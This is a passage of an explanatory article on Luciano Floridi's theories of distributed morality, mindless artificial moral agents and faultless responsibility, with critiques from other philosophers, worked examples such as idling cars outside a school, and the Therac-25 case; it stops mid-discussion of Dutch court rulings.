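# Distributed morality and faultless responsibility: Luciano Floridi and the Oxford Digital Ethics Lab on who answers for AI

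## The problem: harm from acts that are each harmless

Distributed morality is the idea that acts which are each morally neutral, or too slight to matter, can together produce a good or evil outcome. The philosopher Luciano Floridi developed it as part of a theory of responsibility for societies in which people, companies and computer programs constantly interact. He also argued that an artificial system can be a source of good or evil without having a mind, and that every agent that helped cause a distributed outcome should by default be held fully responsible for it. Floridi later led the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford, which applied these ideas to the ethics of artificial intelligence.

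Suppose forty parents are parked on a narrow street outside a primary school, each with the engine idling for three or four minutes. The exhaust from one car has no effect on anyone's lungs that a doctor could detect, but the exhaust from all forty pollutes the air enough to bring on a child's asthma attack. The causes of the harm are clear, yet it is hard to say what any one parent did wrong.

### The usual conditions of responsibility

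The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over events, must know or be able to consider what may follow, and must be free to choose.

The parents at the school gate act freely, since nobody makes them leave their engines on. Their knowledge is partial, because a parent knows roughly what one engine does, but perhaps not how many others will be idling or that a child with asthma is on the pavement. The most serious problem is causal contribution. Every parent adds some exhaust, but if any one of them had switched off, the other thirty-nine engines would still have brought on the attack. According to the encyclopedia, it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided an accident by acting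 differently, and by that test none of the forty drivers is to blame. A notice about idling would fix the lack of knowledge but not the lack of control, because one parent who reads it and switches off still does not prevent the attack.

Computing makes such cases more common and harder to trace. The encyclopedia's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she missed the sign of an overdose. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contributed that nobody can easily say who was responsible for what. Several of those people had done something wrong, however,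 so an inquiry can find faults even if it struggles to divide the blame, whereas an inquiry into the school gate case might find no fault at all.

It can also be unclear who is responsible when only one machine is involved. The standard account is Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which examines machines that learn. He argued that if an ordinary machine behaves as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. The operating manual sets the boundary between the two, because the operator learns from it what to expect and so gains control of the machine. This rule fails for a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had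 altered its own program to suit the traffic in the building. Nor was the error a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors in order to work.

Matthias defines a responsibility gap as a situation where the traditional ways of assigning responsibility offend our sense of justice because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He still holds the manufacturer responsible for some things, such as selling the lifts without proper warnings. The gap's existence is disputed. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) sorts the literature into those who accept the gap, those who accept it and think it can be solved, and those who deny it.

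In Matthias's lift example, the manufacturer loses control because the machine learns. At the school gate, each parent is in control of the car, and the problem comes from the number of cars. A network of many learning programs could have both problems.

### Three papers and a laboratory

Floridi's work on this problem predates Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab (DELab). The first paper, which he wrote with J. W. Sanders, came out of Oxford's Information Ethics Group in 2004. It defended the idea of mindless artificial moral agents and introduced the term "distributed morality". Floridi gave talks on the subject from 2007 and published the full account, *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), while at the University of Hertfordshire. It appeared online in November 2012 and in print in 2013. He had moved to the Oxford Internet Institute by the time of *Faultless responsibility* (2016),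 which addresses who must answer for distributed outcomes. The institute launched DELab on 17 May 2017 with Floridi as its head (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017). Official pages disagree about how long he led it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* gives June 2021 as the end of his directorship, but Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) still called him the lab's director in June 2023. His Oxford professorship ended the next month, when he became founding director of the Yale centre. Cyber Security Oxford's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* lists Taddeo, also a philosopher, as DELab's deputy director. She now leads the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies Research Group, which studies subjects including autonomous weapons, cyber conflict and surveillance. Whether that group formally replaced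 DELab is unclear.

### How neutral acts add up

Floridi uses the term "distributed morality" only for good or evil actions that result from otherwise neutral or negligible interactions among agents, who may be people, artificial systems or a mixture. He explains it by analogy with distributed knowledge, a notion from epistemic logic, the formal study of what agents know. Suppose A knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and B knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but it follows from what they know together, so only the two taken together, as what Floridi calls a "supra-agent", know it. He says a supra-agent could likewise do something good or evil through A's and B's neutral acts.

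The analogy is imperfect. A and B each contribute a piece of knowledge, and the conclusion follows logically from the two, but in the moral case the individual acts can all be morally neutral. Floridi therefore has to explain where the good or evil comes from, and he uses two thresholds to do so.

Floridi starts from the assumption that every act is good, evil or neutral. Followers of Kant count many acts as neutral, since a kindness done out of self-interest earns no moral credit. People who judge by intentions count even more, because they also excuse unintended harm. For consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, no act is quite neutral, because everything has results of some value, even the way someone scratches her head. Floridi rejects this as implausible and adds two thresholds to the consequentialist view. An act is evil only if its harm passes one threshold, and good only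 if its benefit passes the other. Acts with smaller effects are morally negligible, and so are acts whose effects cancel each other out.

Floridi does not say how high the thresholds should be, and concedes that setting them is a serious difficulty. To take an invented example, suppose any harm below 5 units is negligible, and five agents each add 3 units to the same pond. Each act is below the threshold, but the total is 5 × 3 = 15 units, three times the threshold. If any one agent holds back, the total is still 12. With only two agents the total would be 6, and either could reduce it to a negligible 3 by holding back. In general, n agents who each do harm h produce a distributed evil when h is below the threshold T but nh reaches it. If (n − 1)h also reaches T, no single agent's restraint makes the difference, and the usual condition of control fails for all of them.

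The example is also open to an objection, because each of the five agents at the pond does three units of harm. Floridi counts acts as neutral if they have no moral value, have too little to pass a threshold, or offset one another. The agents' acts are neutral in the second sense, and a critic could reply that each agent did a small wrong and that the 15 units are those small wrongs added up.

If the critic is right, the case is closer to the more familiar idea of collective responsibility, in which a whole group answers for what some of its members did, sometimes including members who had no part in it. That idea is as old as the Old Testament proverb about parents who eat sour grapes and children whose teeth suffer for it. Floridi grants that such cases may reduce to a sum of individual human acts that were already good or evil. When three people rob a bank, a court may find it hard to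 divide the blame, but each of them did something wrong. Distributed morality is for cases where no individual act is wrong. In the 2016 paper, Floridi observes that ethics often assumes a combination of morally neutral acts must itself be neutral. His counterexample is the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder who grazes one more cow on shared land does nothing objectionable, yet the pasture is ruined. The contrast with collective responsibility is sharp when the acts are entirely neutral, but for slightly harmful acts, such as leaving an engine running, it holds only if one accepts the thresholds.

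According to Floridi, most acts are morally neutral and tend to stay that way, which he calls moral inertia. Surroundings can also be fault-tolerant, meaning they absorb acts that might have done harm. For example, a driver speeds on the motorway and nothing happens because the rest of the system copes. Floridi still calls the driver irresponsible for relying on that tolerance without warrant. The system can bear only so much pressure, so the driver could not want everyone to do the same. Inertia can also keep good acts from having an effect, as when some forms of charity are too weak to change anything for the people they should help.

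This approach judges acts by their effects on the moral patient, the person or thing acted upon. Floridi chooses it because the agents in a mixed system may include programs with no mind, which have motives only in a metaphorical sense. He therefore describes all agents, including humans, without reference to their intentions, and asks only whether the environment and its inhabitants end up better or worse off. Malice, carelessness and bad luck look the same at this level of description, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to bring intentions back in afterwards.

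### Aggregation, fragmentation and infraethics

Most of Floridi's examples involve good outcomes. The Co-operative Bank in Britain issued credit cards linked to particular charities. The charity received £15 for each new account, another £2.50 if the customer used it within six months, and 25p for every £100 the customer spent on the card or transferred to it. Between 1994 and 2007 the Oxfam cards raised £3 million. The case shows how small sums can add up to a large one, but it is a weaker example of good coming from neutral acts, because the bank designed the scheme to help charities and customers presumably knew what sort of card they were taking out.

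The card does show that someone can design how small acts add up. Floridi recommends aggregation, which gathers possibly good acts until they have enough weight to matter, and fragmentation, which isolates possibly evil acts so that they stay below the threshold. At the school, fragmentation might mean spreading the forty cars over several streets, which would protect the child if the fumes thinned out enough. The policy looks worse where harms simply add up. A thief who takes a penny from each of a million accounts has fragmented the loss but has still stolen £10,000. Whether fragmentation removes an evil or only hides it depends on whether small doses are harmless to those who receive them.

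Governments can pursue both policies with incentives and penalties, and engineers can use technical mechanisms that Floridi calls moral enablers. The same mechanism can have good or evil results. For example, peer-to-peer software, which links users' computers directly, can combine neutral acts into either.

Particular mechanisms rest on what Floridi calls infraethics, meaning the expectations, attitudes and practices that make good conduct easier without being good in themselves. His examples include trust, reliability, privacy, transparency and freedom of expression. He compares infraethics to the unwritten habits whose collapse helps turn a country into a failed state. He also compares it to plumbing, because better pipes improve the flow of water but not its quality, and leaky pipes waste good water. Even a society of angels would need norms for working together, and a society of Nazi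 fanatics could have high levels of trust. His practical example of an infraethics is bicycle sharing, which depends on docking stations, satellite tracking and links to public transport. No component achieves much alone, and there is almost no environmental benefit unless enough people ride. People can also use the bicycles for bad ends, such as robbing a bank.

Infraethics and moral values are harder to separate than the plumbing analogy suggests. Many people value privacy and free expression for their own sake, and Floridi admits that the two are never separate in reality. Enablers such as privacy and transparency can also conflict, and choosing between them takes a moral judgement that infraethics cannot supply.

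### An action, or only an effect?

Floridi refers throughout to distributed moral actions, but a distributed outcome may not be an action. Forty parents each left an engine on, and a child had an asthma attack. On the ordinary view, the attack was an effect of those forty acts, and there was no further act of causing it. Calling the outcome an action seems to require someone who did it.

The philosopher John Searle had a similar difficulty with the actions of individuals. In a passage quoted by Calderonio, he admits that he does not know how to separate unintentional actions from features "so far from the intention that they are not actions at all". A parent who knocks over a cyclist while parking has done something unintentionally. The asthma attack is further from anything a parent meant to do, and no single parent caused it.

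Floridi's reply, as far as he gives one, is to appeal to the supra-agent. In a footnote to the garage example, he says that C is the agent that seems to know Q at the level of abstraction (the chosen set of observable features) at which A and B are not visible. By the same reasoning, an observer who sees only the street and the child, and no individual cars, could treat the traffic as one agent that caused the attack. This is plausible for a company, or for a team that works through a shared software platform, where the parts coordinate, but it is a stretch for forty strangers in parked cars. If a coarse enough description can turn any crowd into an agent, we learn rather little by calling something an agent.

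Much of the theory works without calling the crowd an agent. We can judge that the child is worse off from the effect alone. Holding someone responsible requires an agent, but it need not be the crowd. In 2016 Floridi assigned responsibility to the individual members of a network and expressly not to the network itself.

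## Moral agents without mental states

Floridi's account of distributed outcomes treats computer programs as agents alongside people, an idea he had already defended with J. W. Sanders. Philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, such as torture, which comes from human agency, and natural evil, such as earthquakes, which does not. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, pointed out that autonomous software was producing cases that did not fit neatly under either heading. Three years later, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they gave a general argument that some artificial systems are moral agents:

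1. Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it.
2. At the level suited to the question, an agent is a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
3. Some artificial systems have all three properties at that level.
4. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of action that can cause moral good or evil.
5. Some artificial agents are capable of such action, so they are moral agents.

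No step requires a mind, and Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality".

### Levels of abstraction and the matchbox machine

A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a specified range of values, plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Suppose we overhear three people discussing an object we can't see. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers, mentions its replacement engine and worn leather. Carole, an economist, mentions the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car. Each uses different observables to describe it, and all three descriptions can be correct.

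An observer can describe anything that changes as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. These conditions are modest enough that a swinging pendulum counts as autonomous, though a rock filmed for half a minute meets none of them.

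The clearest example of adaptability is MENACE, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. The beads in a box stand for the legal moves, and the operator draws one at random to choose the move. If MENACE loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of the colour drawn to each box used, and after a win, three. Losing moves become rarer, and after enough games MENACE stops losing.

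Someone who watches MENACE play a single game sees a system that responds to its opponent and makes its own moves, but does not see it learn. Over a long series of games its results improve, so its rule for choosing moves appears to change, and at this level MENACE is an agent. An observer who opens the boxes and reads the instructions sees only one unchanging procedure for drawing, adding and removing beads. At that level MENACE is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

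In symbols, let *s* be the position on the board and *f* the rule that gives the odds of each reply to the opponent's move. An observer of the series sees *f* change from game to game. An observer who can also see the beads, *b*, counts them as part of the state, so a single fixed rule *F* covers everything that happens to the pair (*s*, *b*). One can enlarge the state of any computer program in this way, so a program that learns is never adaptable for an observer who can see enough of it.

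Floridi and Sanders accept this. They argue that most users of commercial software cannot read its code, so the appropriate level for them leaves the code out. The result is still odd, because a company could publish its program's code and thereby end the program's agency for anyone able to read it. Present-day language models raise the same difficulty. A model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) usually stay fixed while people use it, but its answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation. A user may see a system that learns, while an engineer who treats the whole conversation as input sees a fixed rule.

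### The hospital case and the threshold

To extend their account from agents to moral agents, Floridi and Sanders imagine two entities, H and W, looking after patients in a hospital. Both record patients' conditions, adjust the room temperature and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. H kills a patient and W cures another. One is human and the other artificial, but an observer who sees only how interactive, autonomous and adaptable they are cannot tell which is which. Both caused moral good or evil, so both are moral agents by Floridi and Sanders's criterion.

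To judge whether an agent is good, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, which is separate from the criterion. It takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value, such as a percentage. People agree on a maximum, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if it always stays within the tolerance, and evil if any of its actions exceeds it. In 2001 they had counted an email filter's action as bad if it misplaced even one message. The later version allows a filter a fixed percentage of mistakes. If the tolerance is 1 per cent, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is good and one that misplaces 15 is evil.

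"Good" here means something close to "works as agreed". A simple error rate counts a lost hospital letter the same as an advertisement that slips through, unless somebody weights them differently. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. They also admit that applying the test to MENACE is somewhat contrived. MENACE would behave unethically if it kept losing after a fair learning period and so ruined the market for a computer game. In these examples, the people who set the standard make the moral judgement, and the program only meets the standard or fails to.

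### Goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders consider four reasons for denying that an artificial system is a moral agent. They easily answer the objection that it has no goals. Programs can pursue and revise goals, so one could add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and H and W would both still pass. Floridi and Sanders leave goals out because the simpler description also fits groups and organisations, which matter for distributed morality.

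They answer the objection that an artificial agent has no intentions by saying that nobody has guaranteed access to another's mental states. They argue that we can observe whether something takes part in moral life, and that whether it means to do so matters only later, when we ask about responsibility. But this reply does not show that intentions are irrelevant. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, point out that nobody directly experiences another person's pain either, yet pain is central to how we judge what people do to each other.

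Their answer about freedom is weaker. They say that artificial agents are not deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But MENACE is non-deterministic only because the operator draws beads at random, and a random draw does not give the machine control over its moves. The second claim assumes that the program chooses, which is what the critic doubts.

Floridi and Sanders take the objection from responsibility most seriously, and they concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. The critic infers that such an agent is merely a cause, like a falling branch. Floridi and Sanders answer that identifying the source of a good or evil action differs from deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame. They call an agent accountable for a morally good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be morally responsible,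 the agent must also have had the right intentional states.

Floridi and Sanders support the distinction between accountability and responsibility with cases in which people already seem to make it. Parents evaluate what a small child does before the child is old enough to be responsible. An owner rewards a search-and-rescue dog for helping to save a life, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. They hold that he was accountable for the evil because he was its source, but not responsible for it.

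The examples of children, dogs and Oedipus show that we can trace a morally important act to someone or something without blaming them. They give much less support to *mindless* agency, because all three have minds. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, can accept the dog as an agent, since dogs perform acts even though they cannot deliberate about reasons. He argues that a tree is different because it does not grow leaves by performing an act. Floridi and Sanders need an example that has no more mind than the tree but is still clearly an agent.

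They describe the practical consequences of accountability as forms of censure. People who break shared rules may face disapproval, isolation or, at the extreme, execution. For an artificial agent, the counterparts are monitoring and repair, removal to a disconnected part of the network, and deletion without a backup. Antivirus programs already offer a similar choice when they find an infected file. These measures are not punishment, just as engineers do not punish a river when they raise its banks. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for the word "agent", since we can keep a river from flooding without regarding it as an agent.

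### Does an action need a mind?

On the standard philosophical account, an action is behaviour that comes from the agent's own mental states. In Brey's (2014) example from *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, John acts when he drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrated and believes it will quench his thirst, but not when he blinks because of sand in his eye. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report, and agree with, Deborah Johnson's 2006 argument that something can act only if it has inner mental states, especially an intention to act. They argue that a program that screens job applicants may do serious harm, but its output is behaviour and not action because it processes data without grasping justice or injury.

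On that account, the criterion for moral agency excludes current programs because it requires *action* that can cause good or evil. Floridi and Sanders use the word in a less demanding sense, to mean roughly a change that a system of the right kind brings about.

Himma goes further than Johnson and holds that every condition of moral agency presupposes consciousness. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues for a similar view in more detail. A moral zombie would behave as we do, giving to charity or betraying friends, but would feel nothing. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of their functions, and that neither can be a moral agent. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it would only be following an instruction. The strain on the person's arms would not be a *reason* for the robot, which has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. She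 argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it.

She also objects that autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense is irrelevant, since a tornado also operates without human help. They can reply that they also require adaptability, and a tornado does not learn. Bacteria in a hospital ward are a harder case. A colony exchanges chemicals with its surroundings, changes without outside prompting, and becomes resistant to drugs as the surviving cells multiply. It can also kill patients. At a level of abstraction that includes these features but leaves out the genes, the colony seems to meet every condition. Floridi and Sanders could accept it as a moral agent, but then much of what they first called natural evil would become the work of moral agents.

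Stahl responded to an earlier version of the argument in the paper on artificial agents with *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, published in the same year as that paper. He held that a moral agent needs understanding rather than feeling. Suppose someone pushes an old lady off the pavement. The push may be an attempt to kill her, or it may save her from a reckless skater. Stahl argued that no algorithm can settle in advance which of the countless facts matter, and that people can tell because they share a social world in which the facts have meaning. He applied a test that Colin Allen and colleagues had introduced in 2000, under which a computer counts as a moral agent if people who discuss morality with it cannot tell it from a human being. He doubted that any computer would pass soon. He limited this conclusion to the computers of his day, and it has dated, since language models can now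 discuss what would make the push right or wrong. Whether they understand what they write is still disputed, and Stahl thought that passing the test would leave their moral status open.

Some recent work keeps mental states as a requirement but questions whether consciousness is needed. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers whether an AI that feels nothing could have an effective desire to act on principles of justice. On some theories, wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, which requires no feeling. The argument is about what is conceivable, and does not show that any existing system has such a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines language agents, which are language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan, and argues that on a wide range of theories some existing artificial systems have mental states.

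These arguments help the case for artificial moral agents, but only for those with mental states. If a language agent has beliefs and desires, it may meet Johnson's condition, though Himma and Véliz would still ask whether it feels anything. Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid the question of mental states by choosing a level of abstraction that leaves them out.

### Who chooses the level?

Much therefore depends on whether that choice is legitimate. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Johnson and Keith Miller argued in 2008 that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards, and that moving to another level to include machines assumes the conclusion. The hospital case is open to this objection. We cannot tell H from W because the description leaves out whatever might distinguish them, and a description that thin would also fail to distinguish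 murder from a fatal accident.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi moves from "this system is a moral agent at a certain level" to "this system really is a moral agent". They argue that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind. Floridi would reject the contrast, since he thinks nobody can identify an agent except at some level of abstraction. He also denies that all levels are equally good, because we can rank them by how well they explain a system or serve a purpose. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of relativism, but it requires him to show that his level suits moral questions. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues that it does not, because it is too artificial and too simple to count as a natural characterisation of morality.

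In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, and treat the program's behaviour as controlled by a table. If the program cannot modify the table, the designer can see that it clearly differs from a human being, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. They then consider a program that can rewrite the whole table, learn, and form something like intentions. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even if this program meets all the conditions Floridi and Sanders set.

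The program may still be accountable in the 2004 sense, because a program can be the source of a harm for which its designer is to blame. But there is a reason not to choose the user's level when asking who should answer for the harm: the designer could see and change more than the user. A description that leaves this out will miss the person with the most control.

### What is left besides the word "agent"

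Much of this dispute is over what "agent" means. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have a subjective point of view or much moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually assume more. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise distinguishes a demanding sense of "artificial moral agent", which brings rights and responsibilities, from a weaker sense, borrowed from software engineering, which does not. Floridi and Sanders use something close to the weaker sense. They do not want to blame programs, and most of their critics do not deny that programs cause moral harm.

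Brey thinks the choice of words still matters, and judges a concept by whether it brings out important features of things without obscuring others. He mainly argues against the more radical view that all artefacts, even bridges and knives, can be moral agents, but he also rejects the proposal to drop responsibility from the definition. He says we can argue with a moral agent but can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. He would call anything that helps bring about a moral outcome a "moral factor", and reserve "quasi-moral agent" for programs that can deliberate about right and wrong without being responsible.

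The term "moral factor" avoids suggesting that a program might deserve blame, but it is very broad. It covers a pothole that slows traffic as well as a program that learns from its users. The program's adaptability matters in practice, because a safety inspector who approves it cannot assume that it will behave the same way next year. One could distinguish adaptable systems from other moral factors without calling them moral agents. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, for example, Dung (2025) describes systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, and by their abilities to affect the world directly, plan ahead and act for reasons.

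Floridi has kept the word "agency" and become more definite about what artificial agents lack. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models can act successfully without being intelligent. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI as solving problems and shaping outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. In 2004 he and Sanders set aside the question of whether artificial agents have mental states. He now answers that they don't, a claim that *AI Wellbeing* gives some reason to doubt. Wong (2025) complains that the literature, including Floridi's 2023 paper, assumes that artificial systems can act. The complaint is less fair to the 2004 paper, which at least offers criteria for agency and defends them.

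Redefining "agent" would not settle two disagreements. The first is whether a being that feels nothing could ever act for moral reasons. The second is about the responsibility of the people behind the machine. Floridi and Sanders think their view has the advantage that we no longer have to search for a responsible individual every time something evil happens, since the source may not be human. They do not excuse the creators of artificial agents, whose responsibility they say needs further analysis, but others may use the same language to do so. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn of an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because this can shift blame from companies to opaque neural networks.

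The word "accountable" adds to this risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability and blameworthiness, so a reader who learns that a program is accountable may well conclude that its maker is not. That does not follow from the 2004 sense of the word. If an email filter hides a hospital letter and the patient misses an operation, the filter is accountable in that sense and someone should repair or delete it, but the maker, the hospital or someone else may still owe the patient compensation.

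## Faultless responsibility: the mechanism and its fairness

When an email filter hides a hospital letter, investigators can ask what the filter's maker and the hospital should have done differently. Floridi's 2016 paper deals with outcomes for which investigators would find no fault, because each party's actions were harmless. He proposes holding every agent that helped cause such an outcome fully responsible for it, unless the agent can show grounds for exemption.

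### Intentions do not add up

Suppose Alice and Bob live in flats whose sinks drain into the same pipe. Alice cleans her sink with bleach while Bob uses an acidic limescale remover on his. The liquids mix in the pipe and give off chlorine gas, which makes a neighbour ill, although Alice and Bob only meant to clean their sinks.

In Floridi's terms, intention is not closed under causation, which means that intending a cause does not amount to intending its effects. This holds for one person and for several:

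- If Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it does not follow that Alice means to cause *b*.
- If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*.

Floridi thinks this is why ethics has neglected distributed outcomes. Moral philosophers have mostly wanted to know whom to punish or reward, often for legal or religious reasons. Punishing people for what they did not intend looks arbitrary, so it cannot guide anyone's choices. Since nobody intended *C*, nobody can fairly be punished for it, and no one is responsible under an ethics built on intention.

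The argument skips a step, because we also blame people for carelessness. If the bottle carries a warning about acids and Alice knows that the pipe is shared, she may well be to blame for gas she never meant to produce. None of the three usual conditions of responsibility requires that the person intended the harm. So Floridi's problem arises only when nobody was careless either, for example when no one could have foreseen the result or one person's restraint would not have prevented it. The forty parents idling at the school gate may be such a case, but these cases are fewer than they would be if lack of intention were enough to remove blame.

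### From the agent to the affected system

Floridi says that ethics can look at the cook, the cooking or the cooked. Virtue ethics examines the agent's character, while deontology and consequentialism examine the act. For distributed outcomes, he prefers to ask what state the affected system ends up in.

He illustrates this with a finite state automaton, the kind of logical scheme that describes a vending machine. It has four states, S₁ to S₄, and three actions. A transition rule, *f*: S × A → S, gives the next state for each combination of state and action. Floridi stipulates that S₁ is evil, S₂ and S₃ are neutral and S₄ is good. In one transition, action A_b takes the system from S₂ to S₁, from neutral to evil. An observer who sees only the states can tell that things have got worse, without knowing who acted or why.

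That is hard to dispute, but an earthquake also leaves a town in a worse state, and no one is responsible for it. Floridi gets from the bad state to responsible agents by definition. He uses "responsibility" to mean being the source of a state of the system, and adds that the source is *therefore* morally answerable for it, open to praise or blame. In 2004 he and Sanders had kept being the source separate from being morally answerable. He now joins them mainly for a practical reason, which is that if every contributor has to answer for the outcome, the next outcome should be better.

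### The five steps

Floridi pictures a society as a neural network. Past events and circumstances go in, the agents respond to them and to one another, and a distributed moral action comes out. The agents must be able to learn and to change their behaviour, or there would be no point in holding them responsible. He then allocates responsibility in five steps:

1. Identify the distributed moral action, *C*.
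2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold each agent in the network equally and maximally responsible for *C*, by default.
4. Correct *C* into a better outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory, according to whatever account of good and evil one has adopted.

At the school, the head teacher would trace the asthma attack to the forty cars and tell each driver that he or she is fully responsible for it. Some parents would switch off their engines and others might walk. If the air was still bad a week later, the school would repeat the steps, perhaps with staggered collection times.

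Floridi considers the first two steps conceptually uncontroversial, though sometimes impossible in practice. Identifying the network seems harder than he suggests. If thirty engines are enough to bring on the attack and forty are running, no single engine is necessary or sufficient for it. Floridi leaves the choice of a theory of causation to later work. One could count a driver as a cause if her engine belongs to some group of thirty that was just enough, which would include all forty drivers. But the council that made the street so narrow and the school that lets every class out at once also helped to cause the attack. Where one draws the boundary of the network matters a great deal, because anyone inside it is fully responsible and anyone outside it is not responsible at all.

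It is also unclear what full responsibility means for a program. Floridi mentions the bots that made about 15 per cent of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014, and says that responsibility for their mistakes is a matter of distributed action, a topic he leaves for another article. He and Sanders had ruled out blaming artificial agents, so a bot's share of responsibility is presumably just to be repaired or removed, and any blame falls on the humans in the network.

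### Back propagation and equal shares

The idea of sending responsibility backwards through a network comes from back propagation, the standard method of training neural networks. The method starts from the error in the output and works back to find how much a small change in each weight (the strength of a link) would alter that error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Each link's share of the correction depends on its input. Suppose a network has three links with inputs *x* = (1, 0.5, 0.1) and weights *w* all equal to 1, so the output is *y* = *w*·*x* = 1.6. If the target is 0 and the error is ½*y*², the derivative of the error with respect to each weight is *y* times that link's input. The corrections are therefore proportional to 1.6, 0.8 and 0.16. The first link gets ten times the correction of the third, and a link whose input is 0 gets none.

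The analogy supports tracing a bad outcome back to its sources and exempting an agent that contributed nothing, but not holding the rest equally responsible. Floridi describes the method as subtracting from each weight the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and these derivatives usually differ. Equal corrections would also be inefficient, because lowering the first weight by 0.16 reduces the output by 0.16, while the same change to the third reduces it by only 0.016.

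Equal allocation therefore needs a separate argument. In some cases the contributions are about the same, as with forty similar cars. In other cases nobody can measure them, and an equal default at least gives each agent a reason to produce evidence. Floridi relies most on the argument from deterrence, and he draws on law and logic to make it.

### Strict liability and common knowledge

Under strict liability, a person must answer for damage even if no one proves fault, negligence or intention. The injured party must still prove the damage and its cause. Common examples of those held liable are the keeper of an animal, the maker of a defective product and the operator of a nuclear plant. The animal example suits Floridi's purpose well because the keeper answers for an agent to which we can hardly attribute moral intentions. Floridi calls strict liability an inspiration and not a template.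 He took the name "faultless responsibility" from one of the paper's anonymous reviewers.

The difference from the legal model matters for fairness. Floridi notes that strict liability can rest on causing the damage or on a decision about who should carry a risk, and he draws mainly on causation. Yet the legal examples seem fair in large part because of risk: the plant operator chose a dangerous business, profits from it and can insure against accidents. A parent collecting a child from school has done nothing comparable.

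Strict liability also gave rise to corporate liability, which lets a court hold a company liable for what its employees do. Floridi deliberately departs from the law here by assigning faultless responsibility to the individual agents, so that it is "'theirs' (agents') not 'its' (network's)". He worries that otherwise "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". For example, if the head teacher blamed "the traffic", no parent would have a reason to switch off.

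Floridi takes the idea of common knowledge from epistemic logic. A group has common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a head teacher writes to each parent separately about a new rule, every parent may know the rule without knowing whether the others have read the letter. Announcing it to all of them in the school hall removes that doubt. Once agents have common knowledge that each will answer for the whole outcome, Floridi expects them to restrain themselves and one another, perhaps so well that the harm never occurs and nobody has to repeat the steps. He regards this as the substantive difference from collective responsibility.

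A reviewer pointed out that publishing a law does not ensure that people know it. Floridi answered that he was using the terms as logicians do. That settles the terminology, but his mechanism works only if the agents learn of the rule, and a large network of strangers and programs has no single place to announce it to all of them.

### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi cites two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court as evidence that something like his mechanism already exists. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side if they endanger nobody. In 1948 the court held that when a third joins them, each of the three is entirely responsible, not only the newcomer, because each could very easily correct the situation.

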